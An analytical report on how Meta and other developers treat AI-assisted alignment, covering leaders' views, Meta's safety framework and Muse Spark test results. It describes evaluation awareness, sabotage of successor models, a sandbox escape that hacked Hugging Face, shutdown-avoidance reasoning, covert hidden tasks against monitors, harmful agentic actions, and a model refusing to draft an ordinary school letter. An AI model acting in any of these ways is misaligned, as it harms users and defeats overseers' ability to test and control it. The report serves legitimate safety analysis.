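# AI-assisted alignment in the safety documents of Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers

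## What AI-assisted alignment is, and how to look for it in a safety document

AI-assisted alignment is the use of AI systems to align other AI systems, or to check that they are aligned. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Developers differ in how much of this work they expect AI to do. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have published their thinking on AI-assisted alignment. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the main Chinese developers have published much less, and it is easy to misread because companies use AI in alignment work in several different ways and mention it in several different kinds of document.

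### Alignment, loss of control and automated AI research

Google DeepMind (2025) explains misalignment with the example of an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken. The person who asked for the tickets never thought to forbid this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the paper that sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, gives an example that is harder to notice, in which a system confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that hold up when human overseers examine them. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

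Developers have no dependable way to prevent either, and testing is getting harder. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

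Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. It comes in degrees. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) tried to hack government websites and outside companies. Pistillo and colleagues class that year's incidents as "bounded" loss of control, which is potentially very damaging but can still be contained. They also describe a worse case, which has not happened as far as anyone knows. In that case, a misaligned agent inside an AI company helps train the next model, corrupts the data that shapes the new model's behaviour, and sabotages the tests that would have exposed the problem. The new model is then misaligned too, and more capable.

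That scenario depends on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers. Safety documents often call it automated or autonomous AI R&D. The work includes choosing what to study, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI has advanced much further on some of these steps than on others. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Pistillo and colleagues write that the figure was 5.7 by November. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed human intervention at least once.

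Automated alignment research is the part of this work aimed at alignment, and it draws on largely the same skills as the rest. An agent that can design and run a training experiment can speed up development of the next, more dangerous model, and it can also test a way of making that model honest. So one company may list the ability as a hazard, another as a remedy, and a third as both.

### Four roles for AI in alignment

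In the first role, companies use AI to score a model's answers during training, then adjust the model towards whatever scores well. Google DeepMind's safety team is working on a more ambitious form of this called debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer so that a weaker judge can tell whether it is right. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that a dishonest debater can split an easy problem into so many hard pieces that its opponent cannot find the flawed one. The team's proposed solution, so far theoretical, is to let the opponent assign probabilities to the pieces, which forces the dishonest debater to point out which probability is unreasonable. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check unaided, usually with help from AI. Google DeepMind calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight".

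AI help does not always improve grading. Human raters checked facts much better when the same team gave them evidence that an AI had gathered. But when they also saw the AI's reasoning and confidence, they could come to trust it too much, and overall accuracy fell.

AI can also test and monitor other AI systems. In the open-source tool Petri, one AI system puts another through long adversarial conversations to see whether it misbehaves. Google DeepMind built Gram on Petri, narrowed it to sabotage, and added an automated search for the causes of what it finds. Monitoring happens after testing, while models are at work. According to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those. This is useful because nobody could read them all, but it raises the question of who checks the monitors.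 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify an oversight system made up of AI. Shah and Farquhar say that automated auditing is easy to make progress on, but that they do not know whether it matters for the most serious risks.

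AI can assist human alignment researchers by doing parts of their work. For example, a Google DeepMind researcher who has tried a new training technique can have an agent compare models and quickly report how the technique changed their behaviour. Several of the company's alignment projects have used these agents. People still choose the question, devise the technique and decide what the comparison means.

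In the remaining role, the developer's plan depends on AI as a researcher. The developer expects AI to find the methods that will align later, stronger systems, because people may not find them in time, or at all. Anthropic raised this possibility in August 2026, writing that once Claude does alignment research better than the best human researchers, the company "might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors". The wording is tentative, but the role it describes is far larger than helping people compare two models faster.

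One way to tell the roles apart is to ask what would happen if a company lost the AI. It would work more slowly without assistant agents, and without AI graders it would have to pay people to grade, or grade less. If its plan depends on an AI researcher, it would have no plan for the systems it expects to build.

This is why a company that uses an AI grader in training does not thereby have a plan for AI to solve alignment. People wrote the rules that the grader applies and picked the training method around it. Say a more capable model learns to write false answers that the grader likes. The grader will go on handing out high marks, and somebody else has to notice and invent something better. (Many AI graders have little to do with alignment in any case. One that marks mathematics answers is there to make the model better at mathematics.)

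Debate is hard to classify. Shah and colleagues say that they do not rely purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems, so their approach does need AI to have good judgement, but within a procedure that people designed. Relying on AI to design the procedure is much riskier, and the common complaint that every AI company plans to have AI do its alignment work conflates the two.

### Frameworks, model reports, papers and statements

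A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must test further or add safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a threshold for models that give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI will not release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to 2023, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, proposed it and the first company tried it.

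Safety frameworks spread after a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among them, along with one Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each had one, and no Chinese company did. California law also requires large developers to publish such a framework.

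At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, the companies promised to assess risks, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model at all. They also promised to keep investing in their ability to do these things. They did not promise to explain how they would solve alignment. The full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. The verb "align" occurs in it once, in a sentence about keeping thresholds consistent with international agreements. METR found nine elements to be common in the companies' published frameworks, covering matters such as the security of model files, the timing of tests and the conditions for halting, but a research plan is not among them.

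A model report, also called a system card or preparedness report, gives the safety test results for one model. It can show that the company had an AI tester examine that model, but it doesn't commit the company to doing the same for the next one. A research paper shows that a company's employees tried a method and what resulted, but outsiders often can't tell whether the company adopted it. A leader's statement in an interview or post shows what that person believes or hopes. It may be the only place where the company's larger strategy appears, but the leader can abandon that position the next day without revising any document.

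Finding no AI-assisted alignment work in a developer's safety documents is weak evidence that the developer does none. Shah and Farquhar mention that their oversight team spends most of its effort on debate experiments that they have not yet published. Other laboratories presumably have unpublished work too.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind expect from AI

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that works on deep learning and alignment under human supervision. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an intermediate goal, a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. One reason it gives for the project is that automated research "could help us solve alignment". But it also says it does not know how to safely reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build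 their own improved successors, and that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

Anthropic says that automating alignment research is becoming more important if safety research is to keep pace, and it has run an experiment in which Claude devised ways to fix alignment failures in other models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires a separate published roadmap with concrete plans for alignment and other areas, but in October 2026 Anthropic retired the only goal listed under alignment, saying that it wanted to think about which goals work best. It kept a January 2027 target for using AI to search centralised records of its critical development work for security threats and for concerning behaviour by people or AI. It also thinks it plausible that its systems could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

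Google DeepMind gives AI a smaller role. In their 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues write that their approach is "not primarily targeted" at building an AI that can do safety research, though others could adapt it to that purpose. They add that AI may take on more safety tasks if progress speeds up sharply. The news site The Decoder reported at the time that the company contrasted itself with OpenAI on this point and regarded automation as a supporting tool. The company's position has since shifted somewhat. Shah and Farquhar still refer readers to the 2025 paper for their overall vision, but part of their team now works on aligning current Gemini models, partly in case near-future versions end up driving AI research.

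### Three questions to ask of every developer

The same three questions apply to Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers. The first is which of the four roles the company names. A mention of AI feedback in training points to a grader, and automated red-teaming, in which AI attacks a model to find its weaknesses, points to a tester. The term "scalable oversight" alone is little help, because it covers many methods and a company can use it without having chosen one.

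A company may treat AI's ability to do research as a danger, a help or both. METR found that automated AI research is one of the three dangers that frameworks most often cover, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company that mentions it only as a danger has said that it will measure the ability, and perhaps restrict it. OpenAI treats it as both. Its framework tracks AI self-improvement as a category of severe risk, and its hopes for alignment depend partly on the same ability. The two views are compatible, so a threshold for automated AI research doesn't show whether the company wants to use that research for alignment.

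Has the company given a method, date or resources for the work? OpenAI has given a date, March 2028, and debate is an example of a method. Resources are the hardest to find, even in the documents of the three companies that write most about the subject. OpenAI says its median researcher, ranked by agent use, uses more than $600 of AI computing a day at list prices, but that figure covers all kinds of research, and the company does not give alignment's share.

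## Meta's leaders on whether alignment is a serious risk

Three people have done most to explain Meta's thinking on AI risk, and they disagree. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, thinks people will make AI safe step by step as they learn to build better systems, much as they did with aircraft. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, worries mainly that one company, government or AI system will gain too much power. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits.

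### LeCun's case for ordinary engineering

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He spent twelve years at Meta, five as founding director of its research laboratory FAIR and seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. On 19 November 2025 he told colleagues in a memo that he would leave at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). He now chairs AMI Labs, the company he left to found, so he made his 2026 statements as a former Meta leader.

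His case begins with the limits of language models. In a conference session summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said they lack four abilities: understanding the physical world, remembering things over time, reasoning and planning. He thought human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, but probably from different designs. These would learn how the world works by predicting what happens next in abstract terms, rather than predicting every pixel of a video.

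LeCun has compared worrying about superhuman AI alignment today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, before anyone had built a turbojet. His point is that if dangerous AI will come from a design nobody has yet, nobody can make it safe yet. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post on his views, includes the comparison and adds that he agrees with many safety researchers that language models are uncontrollable, but thinks they are too weak to be a threat.

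He also denies that a more intelligent machine would want to take over. According to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, a French summary of his arguments from October 2026, he sees domination as a biological trait. Humans are social animals who evolved to compete for rank, he argues. A machine has no such history, so it would seek power only if somebody designed it to.

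LeCun told TIME (*Yann LeCun*) that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes real expertise. He thinks people who call AI unsafe are doing the easy part, imagining failures. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI improves gradually, in many fields at different times, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule over people. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park [박], 2026) reported both remarks.

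LeCun proposes a design he calls objective-driven AI. The system would receive a goal, predict the results of the actions open to it, and choose the action that best meets the goal without breaking fixed constraints, which he calls guardrails. These guardrails would be part of the calculation the system makes before it acts, whereas developers of language models train good behaviour into the model and hope it holds in new situations.

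These views lie behind LeCun's response to OpenAI in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it would solve the problem of steering AI much smarter than people within four years and would give the work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing to scale up the work. LeCun replied on Twitter that one cannot just "solve" alignment, "let alone do it in 4 years". He wrote that nobody solved the safety of turbojets, cars, rockets or human societies in that sense, because engineers make things reliable by refining them continuously.

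His objection would apply whatever the deadline, because if safety consists of thousands of small improvements, there is no single solution for an automated researcher to find. He also seems right about the deadline. OpenAI's four years end in July 2027, eight months before the company's current target date for having an automated AI researcher.

### The replies

LeCun is the only one of the three prize-winners who is not deeply concerned about AI risk (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The best-known reply to his claim about domination comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, in a 2019 Facebook debate that Bengio joined. Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee and a person who might switch it off. If the robot can disable that person, doing so makes the coffee more likely to arrive, so the best plan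 includes it, even though the robot has no urge to dominate anyone. Safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that very different goals all give a system reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather resources.

LeCun answered that only a fool would give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without building in safeguards. Both men think a badly specified machine would be dangerous, but they disagree about how hard the safeguards are to write. LeCun's own design depends on an "intrinsic cost", a fixed component that scores how bad each situation is, a little like pain. The critique *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would give strong reason to expect a system capable of human-level science to be controllable or benevolent. It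 also rejects the comparison with 1920, arguing that researchers already have all the information they need to start on the problem.

Both sides can point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He calls such incidents totally preventable, and a better sandbox might well have prevented this one. But OpenAI had not asked the agents to attack anybody. METR, which investigated, concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This closely resembles Russell's coffee robot. Better sandboxes would limit what such agents can reach, but would not change why they try to get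 out.

LeCun's claim about language models is also harder to defend than it was. In Seoul he said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated, "except" in mathematics and software development, which are large exceptions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, with help from Claude. When Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that AI still could not drive a car under all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours of practice. He called it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes replies from critics who objected that the teenager has had 17 years of training, and that driverless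 cars already carry paying passengers.

Even if LeCun is right about driving, that does little to support his argument here, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. An agent could sabotage its successor, the worst case that Pistillo and colleagues describe, without understanding the physical world.

The comparison with aircraft also has problems. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview pointing out that aviation became safe through trial and error that killed thousands of passengers. LeCun would answer that gradual progress keeps early failures small, and the failures of 2026 were contained. But engineers could learn from a turbojet on a test stand because the engine could not detect the test. AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which undermines the kind of testing that made aircraft safe.

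### Zuckerberg: many agents instead of one aligned AI

Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, promised everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals. He began by writing that Meta had seen glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves. He gave safety two sentences, writing that superintelligence would raise new concerns and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about which models it released openly. He did not mention alignment. A sceptical commentator in Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* found "at least one glimmer of foresight" in those lines and little vision in the rest.

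By August 2026, Zuckerberg had set out a theory of alignment in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He lists keeping control of superintelligence among the concerns Meta is working on, so he does not dismiss the risk, but he calls the conventional view of alignment "fundamentally flawed". As he describes it, that view is that researchers who take enough time can perfect the technology and produce a single benevolent superintelligence. He thinks this is impossible because people want incompatible things, and one system would have to put some people's values above others'. As an example of the problem, he mentions a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

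He proposes a balance of power instead. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to have agents that compete with and check each other, and he wants several leading labs to build models with different values. He writes that the most dangerous course is for a lab to train powerful models and keep them for itself.

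In this theory, an agent is aligned if it shares its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. Zuckerberg expects customers to enforce this, because people will not give sensitive tasks to agents that act against them. He reasons that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests.

This inference is weak. Users will notice an agent that books the wrong flight, but they are badly placed to notice the plausible wrong answers that worry Google DeepMind. Wide use would show that people trust their agents, not that the agents deserve it. Millions of agents built on the same model would also share its flaws, so they might not catch each other's mistakes. Customers also never see the models that a company uses internally to build the next model.

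Zuckerberg suggests that a self-improving AI might get 100 times more intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. His remedy is for companies to build enough computing power to use some for self-improvement, so that they stay competitive, and still devote "the significant majority" to people's goals. His own efficiency figure casts doubt on this remedy. If the self-improving system got a tenth of the computing power and became 100 times as efficient, it would outweigh the other nine tenths by about eleven to one, unless the company passed the improvement on to the agents that serve people. Zuckerberg also says that laboratories should watch such systems carefully and coordinate if they see signs of harm. He does not think it inherently harmful for an AI to direct its own goals, so long as the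 overall balance of power favours people.

He also does not give AI a part in solving alignment. In his approach, competing agents limit one another's power, as rival companies do, but he does not suggest that they test one another for misalignment or do alignment research. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. In comments that Fortune (2026) published, he called it a path of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

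A month later Zuckerberg applied the theory to the debate over whether the industry should slow down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on companies to "pace the frontier". Zuckerberg answered in a post on X that each laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe speed, because customers would abandon misaligned agents and companies would be liable for harm. He wrote that trust and alignment were "quickly becoming the most important capabilities" that distinguish models (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He also supported independent evaluators. As proof that a company can slow down alone, he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security", without asking competitors to wait.

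If his account is accurate, the delay was a sacrifice, since in the August essay he called even a two-month lead over competitors "incredibly valuable". That makes it better evidence of good faith than a promise that required no sacrifice, but it also shows how much pressure there is against delaying again. He warned in the same essay that any policy that slowed American releases by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance quickly. The essay does include one safeguard that relies less on his own judgement. Meta's independent directors are to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them.

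### Wang's warning

Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, joined Meta in June 2025, when it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, the data-labelling company he founded. LeCun called him "young" and "inexperienced" in January 2026, although the two seem to have made up since, according to Observer's *Meta Didn't Win Top A.I. Talent With Cash Alone* (2026).

His essay of 22 November 2026 takes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as evidence that superintelligence is arriving. He argues that almost nothing else people do is as intellectually hard, so raw intelligence no longer holds AI back. The remaining limits are specialist know-how, practical connections to other systems and experimentation. He considers AI research far less demanding than the proof, and concludes that the models will be able to "automate all of AI research" (Hindustan Times, *Meta's AI chief talks about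 superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*).

He finds it hard to imagine people controlling either "fully unconstrained" self-improvement or a system 1,000 times more capable than they are. He calls safety, alignment and security "extremely urgent". He also attacks the belief in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and the only question is how to build it safely, which he considers lazy thinking. In a passage from TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he writes that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He thinks a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path".

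Wang does not say whether Meta is on that path, as Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out. The next day he defended the company in a post, citing the Muse delay, Meta's part in the voluntary safety accord that large AI companies signed in September, and Zuckerberg's call to spend most computing power on serving people. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces the post.

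Wang and Zuckerberg support the same policy on computing power but describe the danger differently. Zuckerberg finds an AI that sets its own goals tolerable if other powers balance it. Wang doubts that people could control one that improves itself without constraint. LeCun thinks neither man is describing anything that exists. *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) contrasts Wang's essay with LeCun's mockery of a superintelligence that cannot drive. The claim that Meta doesn't believe in alignment risk fits LeCun's view, but he has left the company.

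Press accounts of Wang's essay mention no proposal to automate alignment research, though his premises seem to lead directly to one. If models can automate all of AI research, they can automate alignment research too. The Riemann proof is weak support for such a proposal, because much of the difficulty in alignment lies in telling whether an answer is right. Mathematicians can check a proof, and Alpöge's has already passed several computer checks.

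### Would ordinary engineering make automated alignment research unnecessary?

If LeCun is right that alignment is a long series of practical improvements, engineers would still want AI tools, just as aircraft designers use simulations heavily. His argument doesn't count against AI that grades answers, searches for faults or runs experiments for human researchers. He does reject a plan in which people build an automated researcher because they think they won't be able to solve the problem themselves.

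Some people who think alignment is very hard reject that plan too. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that current methods would not work on superintelligence. But he objected that a human-level alignment researcher would itself be a general intelligence, able to speed up the development of dangerous AI, and that OpenAI would have to align it first. If each system aligns the next, errors pile up. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could trust an automated researcher's solution, whereas LeCun thinks there is no final solution to find.

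On LeCun's view, the plan is either unnecessary or only less urgent, depending on how fast AI develops. Aviation safety could develop gradually because human engineers designed both the aircraft and the safety measures, at roughly the same pace. If AI systems start designing their successors, human safety engineers could fall behind even if every problem they face is ordinary. They would then need AI to do much of the safety work, or they would need the developers to slow down. LeCun avoids this choice by predicting that progress will stay gradual. Zuckerberg and Wang cannot avoid it as easily because both take self-improving AI seriously, and their answer is to limit how much computing power goes into self-improvement. Neither has said publicly what share of computing power they consider safe, or how much of that share would go to alignment.

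## What Meta's framework and research say about using AI for alignment

Wang is also Meta's Chief AI Officer, who approves the release of new models under the company's safety framework. That framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dated 7 April 2026, treats automated AI research as a danger to measure and gives AI no part in alignment research. Two researchers at FAIR, the laboratory LeCun founded, have made the more ambitious proposal that people and AI systems do AI research together, including safety research. Nothing in the framework indicates that Meta has adopted their idea.

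### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

The framework is in its second version. Meta published the first in February 2025 as the Frontier AI Framework, and it covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Both versions sort models into three levels of risk, and the change log at the end of the second gives the old and new instructions for each level.

| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
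|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

Meta also made the upper levels easier to reach. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that it was the essential factor. Now the test is whether the model could "substantially contribute" to one, meaning that it was a material factor. If a model saved a skilled group months of work on a chemical weapon they could have made without it, it might have stayed below the upper levels under the old standard but probably would not under the new one. Meta will therefore have to act on more models, but the action is milder.

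For example, Meta rated its model Muse Spark "high" for chemical and biological risk before adding safeguards. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added other protections, judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower", and released the model in April 2026.

At the critical level, development may continue only if Meta has completed its risk assessments and has tested safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Development could still halt while people build the safeguards. But stopping is no longer the default under the framework, and Meta's own officers decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Regulation may explain part of the revision, though Meta gives no reason for this change in the change log.

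### Automated AI research as a threat to testing

The new version adds loss of control as a third area of catastrophic risk. Meta counts only cases in which people have no feasible way to regain control and the AI system could significantly affect the real world. This is narrower than Pistillo and colleagues' definition because it excludes failures that people can reverse, such as the "bounded" incidents of 2026. In a footnote, Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would "eventually materialize" if people lost control. That puts the company's written policy much closer to Wang's view than to LeCun's.

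Meta examines how its current means of control could fail and does not try to list possible catastrophes. It concentrates on its ability to find out before release how a model behaves and its ability to monitor the model afterwards.

Automated AI research threatens the first of these. In Meta's scenario, AI speeds up AI development until new capabilities and behaviours appear faster than the company can evaluate them. Even if the model did exactly what Meta's researchers asked, the company would be releasing systems it had not had time to understand.

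Meta looks for this ability in two stages. It first checks whether a model can autonomously and consistently complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional familiar with such work two or more hours. If so, Meta checks whether the model can complete research tasks representative of a senior research engineer's work at the company, "and/or" whether AI progress is substantially faster than before. Models that pass neither this second checkpoint nor any of the others for loss of control are rated "moderate or lower" and need no specific safeguards.

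The phrase "substantially accelerating" is vague, so Meta proposes a benchmark rule in footnote 8. The rule would cover several fields, such as mathematical reasoning, scientific knowledge, multimodal reasoning and agentic tasks. Progress would count as accelerated if, within an 18-month period, the model saturates at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field, each within six months of its release. A model saturates a benchmark when it scores so high that the benchmark can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones.

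Outsiders could at least check this rule, but by the time two benchmarks in every field had saturated, the acceleration could be many months old. The rule also depends on how hard the benchmarks are. An easy one may saturate within weeks even if AI progress has not sped up, and a very hard one might not saturate even during a real acceleration.

Meta does not automatically rate a model "high" or "critical" if it passes the second stage. It would do further analysis and write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe in the setting where people will use it. Meta also considers what the model tends to do, not just what it can do. For example, a model that reaches certain levels of ability should give honest answers at least 40 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. It should take harmful actions at most 50 per cent of the time on Agentic Misalignment,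 a test in which an AI agent can do harm to achieve its goal or avoid being replaced. These limits are generous, and Meta says it may revise them.

### The safeguards and research Meta plans

Meta lists four near-term mitigations for loss of control. It will expand systems that detect the behaviour it worries about, prepare safety cases before models reach the more advanced abilities, research ways to keep models monitorable as they improve, and set up ways to track how far autonomous research is speeding up AI progress. The framework's later "Research Areas of Focus" section lists better evaluations, additional safeguards and more advanced monitoring after release.

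Meta doesn't assign any of this research to AI, though people could use AI for any of it and the detection systems will presumably depend on it. Meta mentions AI's research ability only in the fourth mitigation, where it proposes to measure how that ability affects the speed of progress. It also promises its Director of Alignment and Risk enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment", but gives no amounts.

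Meta acknowledges that relying on AI to supervise AI could be dangerous. Its list of hazards that it cannot yet measure includes people giving up oversight because AI produces more than they can check. This could happen if long-term dependence on AI for supervision causes people to lose the skills they would need to take over again. Meta warns that the loss could be gradual, and that people might then find they cannot intervene effectively when a system malfunctions.

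This hazard follows from Meta's own plans. If the company expands automated detection while its engineers read fewer transcripts each year, it will catch more misbehaviour in the short run but have fewer people who can tell when the detector is wrong. The framework sets no limit on how far automation should replace human review and includes no test of whether engineers can still spot the detector's errors.

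Meta comes closest to treating automated research as helpful in a footnote to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026. There it allows that faster AI progress could equally bring faster progress in evaluation and in defences generally. OpenAI hopes automated research will help with alignment for the same reason, but Meta mentions this only as a possibility and does not build on it.

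### What Meta found in the Muse Spark models

The April report also contains the first results for loss of control. Muse Spark fell short of Meta's bar on all three kinds of test for automated AI research. It solved 42.9 per cent of the hard problems in SWE-bench Verified, which are real software tasks that take a person over an hour, against a bar of about 50 per cent. On 30 past machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench, it earned a medal 15.8 per cent of the time, against a bar of 60 per cent. It had 24 hours for each competition but submitted after about four on average. On AIRS-Bench, which gives the model research problems without any starting code, it beat the best published human result on five of 20 tasks, though on two of those it did so in fewer than half of its attempts.

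From these results, Meta concluded that Muse Spark could not speed up AI development beyond the company's ability to test it. That seems right for April 2026, since the model also trailed its rivals on most of these measures. But the conclusion depends on the model being too weak, so it will stop holding as Meta's models improve.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) gives the new model a score of 77 on AIRS-Bench, where 100 is the best human result, up from 64.8 for its predecessor. On tests of situational awareness, which examine whether a model can discover and overcome constraints in its environment, the score rose from 29.3 to 55.1 per cent. Some of these gains may come from changes in how Meta ran the tests, because the scores for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also rose between the two reports, from 78.5 to 83 on AIRS-Bench and from 41.3 to 54.5 per cent on situational awareness.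 But Muse Spark gained more than Gemini on both. Meta kept its loss-of-control rating at "moderate or lower".

Between these two models, Meta released Muse Spark Contemplating, which has several agents work on a problem together. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta ruled out the danger of accelerated AI research because users could reach the model only through a chat window, where extra reasoning would not make it a better agent. This argument is reasonable for public use but does less to rule out risks inside Meta. In its framework, Meta warns that loss of control may be about as likely with internal use as with any other kind.

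Meta tested monitoring too. It gave Muse Spark an ordinary task and a hidden one, and had another AI watch for the hidden one. The model completed both without being caught in 8.8 per cent of attempts, and in under 2 per cent when the monitor could also read its reasoning. Meta treats a rate of 60 per cent as the sign of a serious problem. Again, the result is reassuring partly because the model lacked skill, as it often finished the hidden task and then abandoned the ordinary one.

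Muse Spark's behaviour under pressure was more worrying. It took harmful actions in 47.7 per cent of the Agentic Misalignment tests, just under Meta's limit of 50 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took none. By July the rate had fallen to 1.1 per cent with Muse Spark 1.1. On MASK, which tests honesty, Muse Spark scored 89.1 per cent, Contemplating scored 82.5 per cent and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 95.7 per cent.

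Apollo Research's findings make such improvements harder to interpret. Apollo tested Muse Spark independently and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested) it had observed in any model. Apollo reported that Muse Spark's reasoning often gave recognition of the test as the reason for its honesty, so Apollo could not tell whether the model's good behaviour reflected its values or its awareness of being tested.

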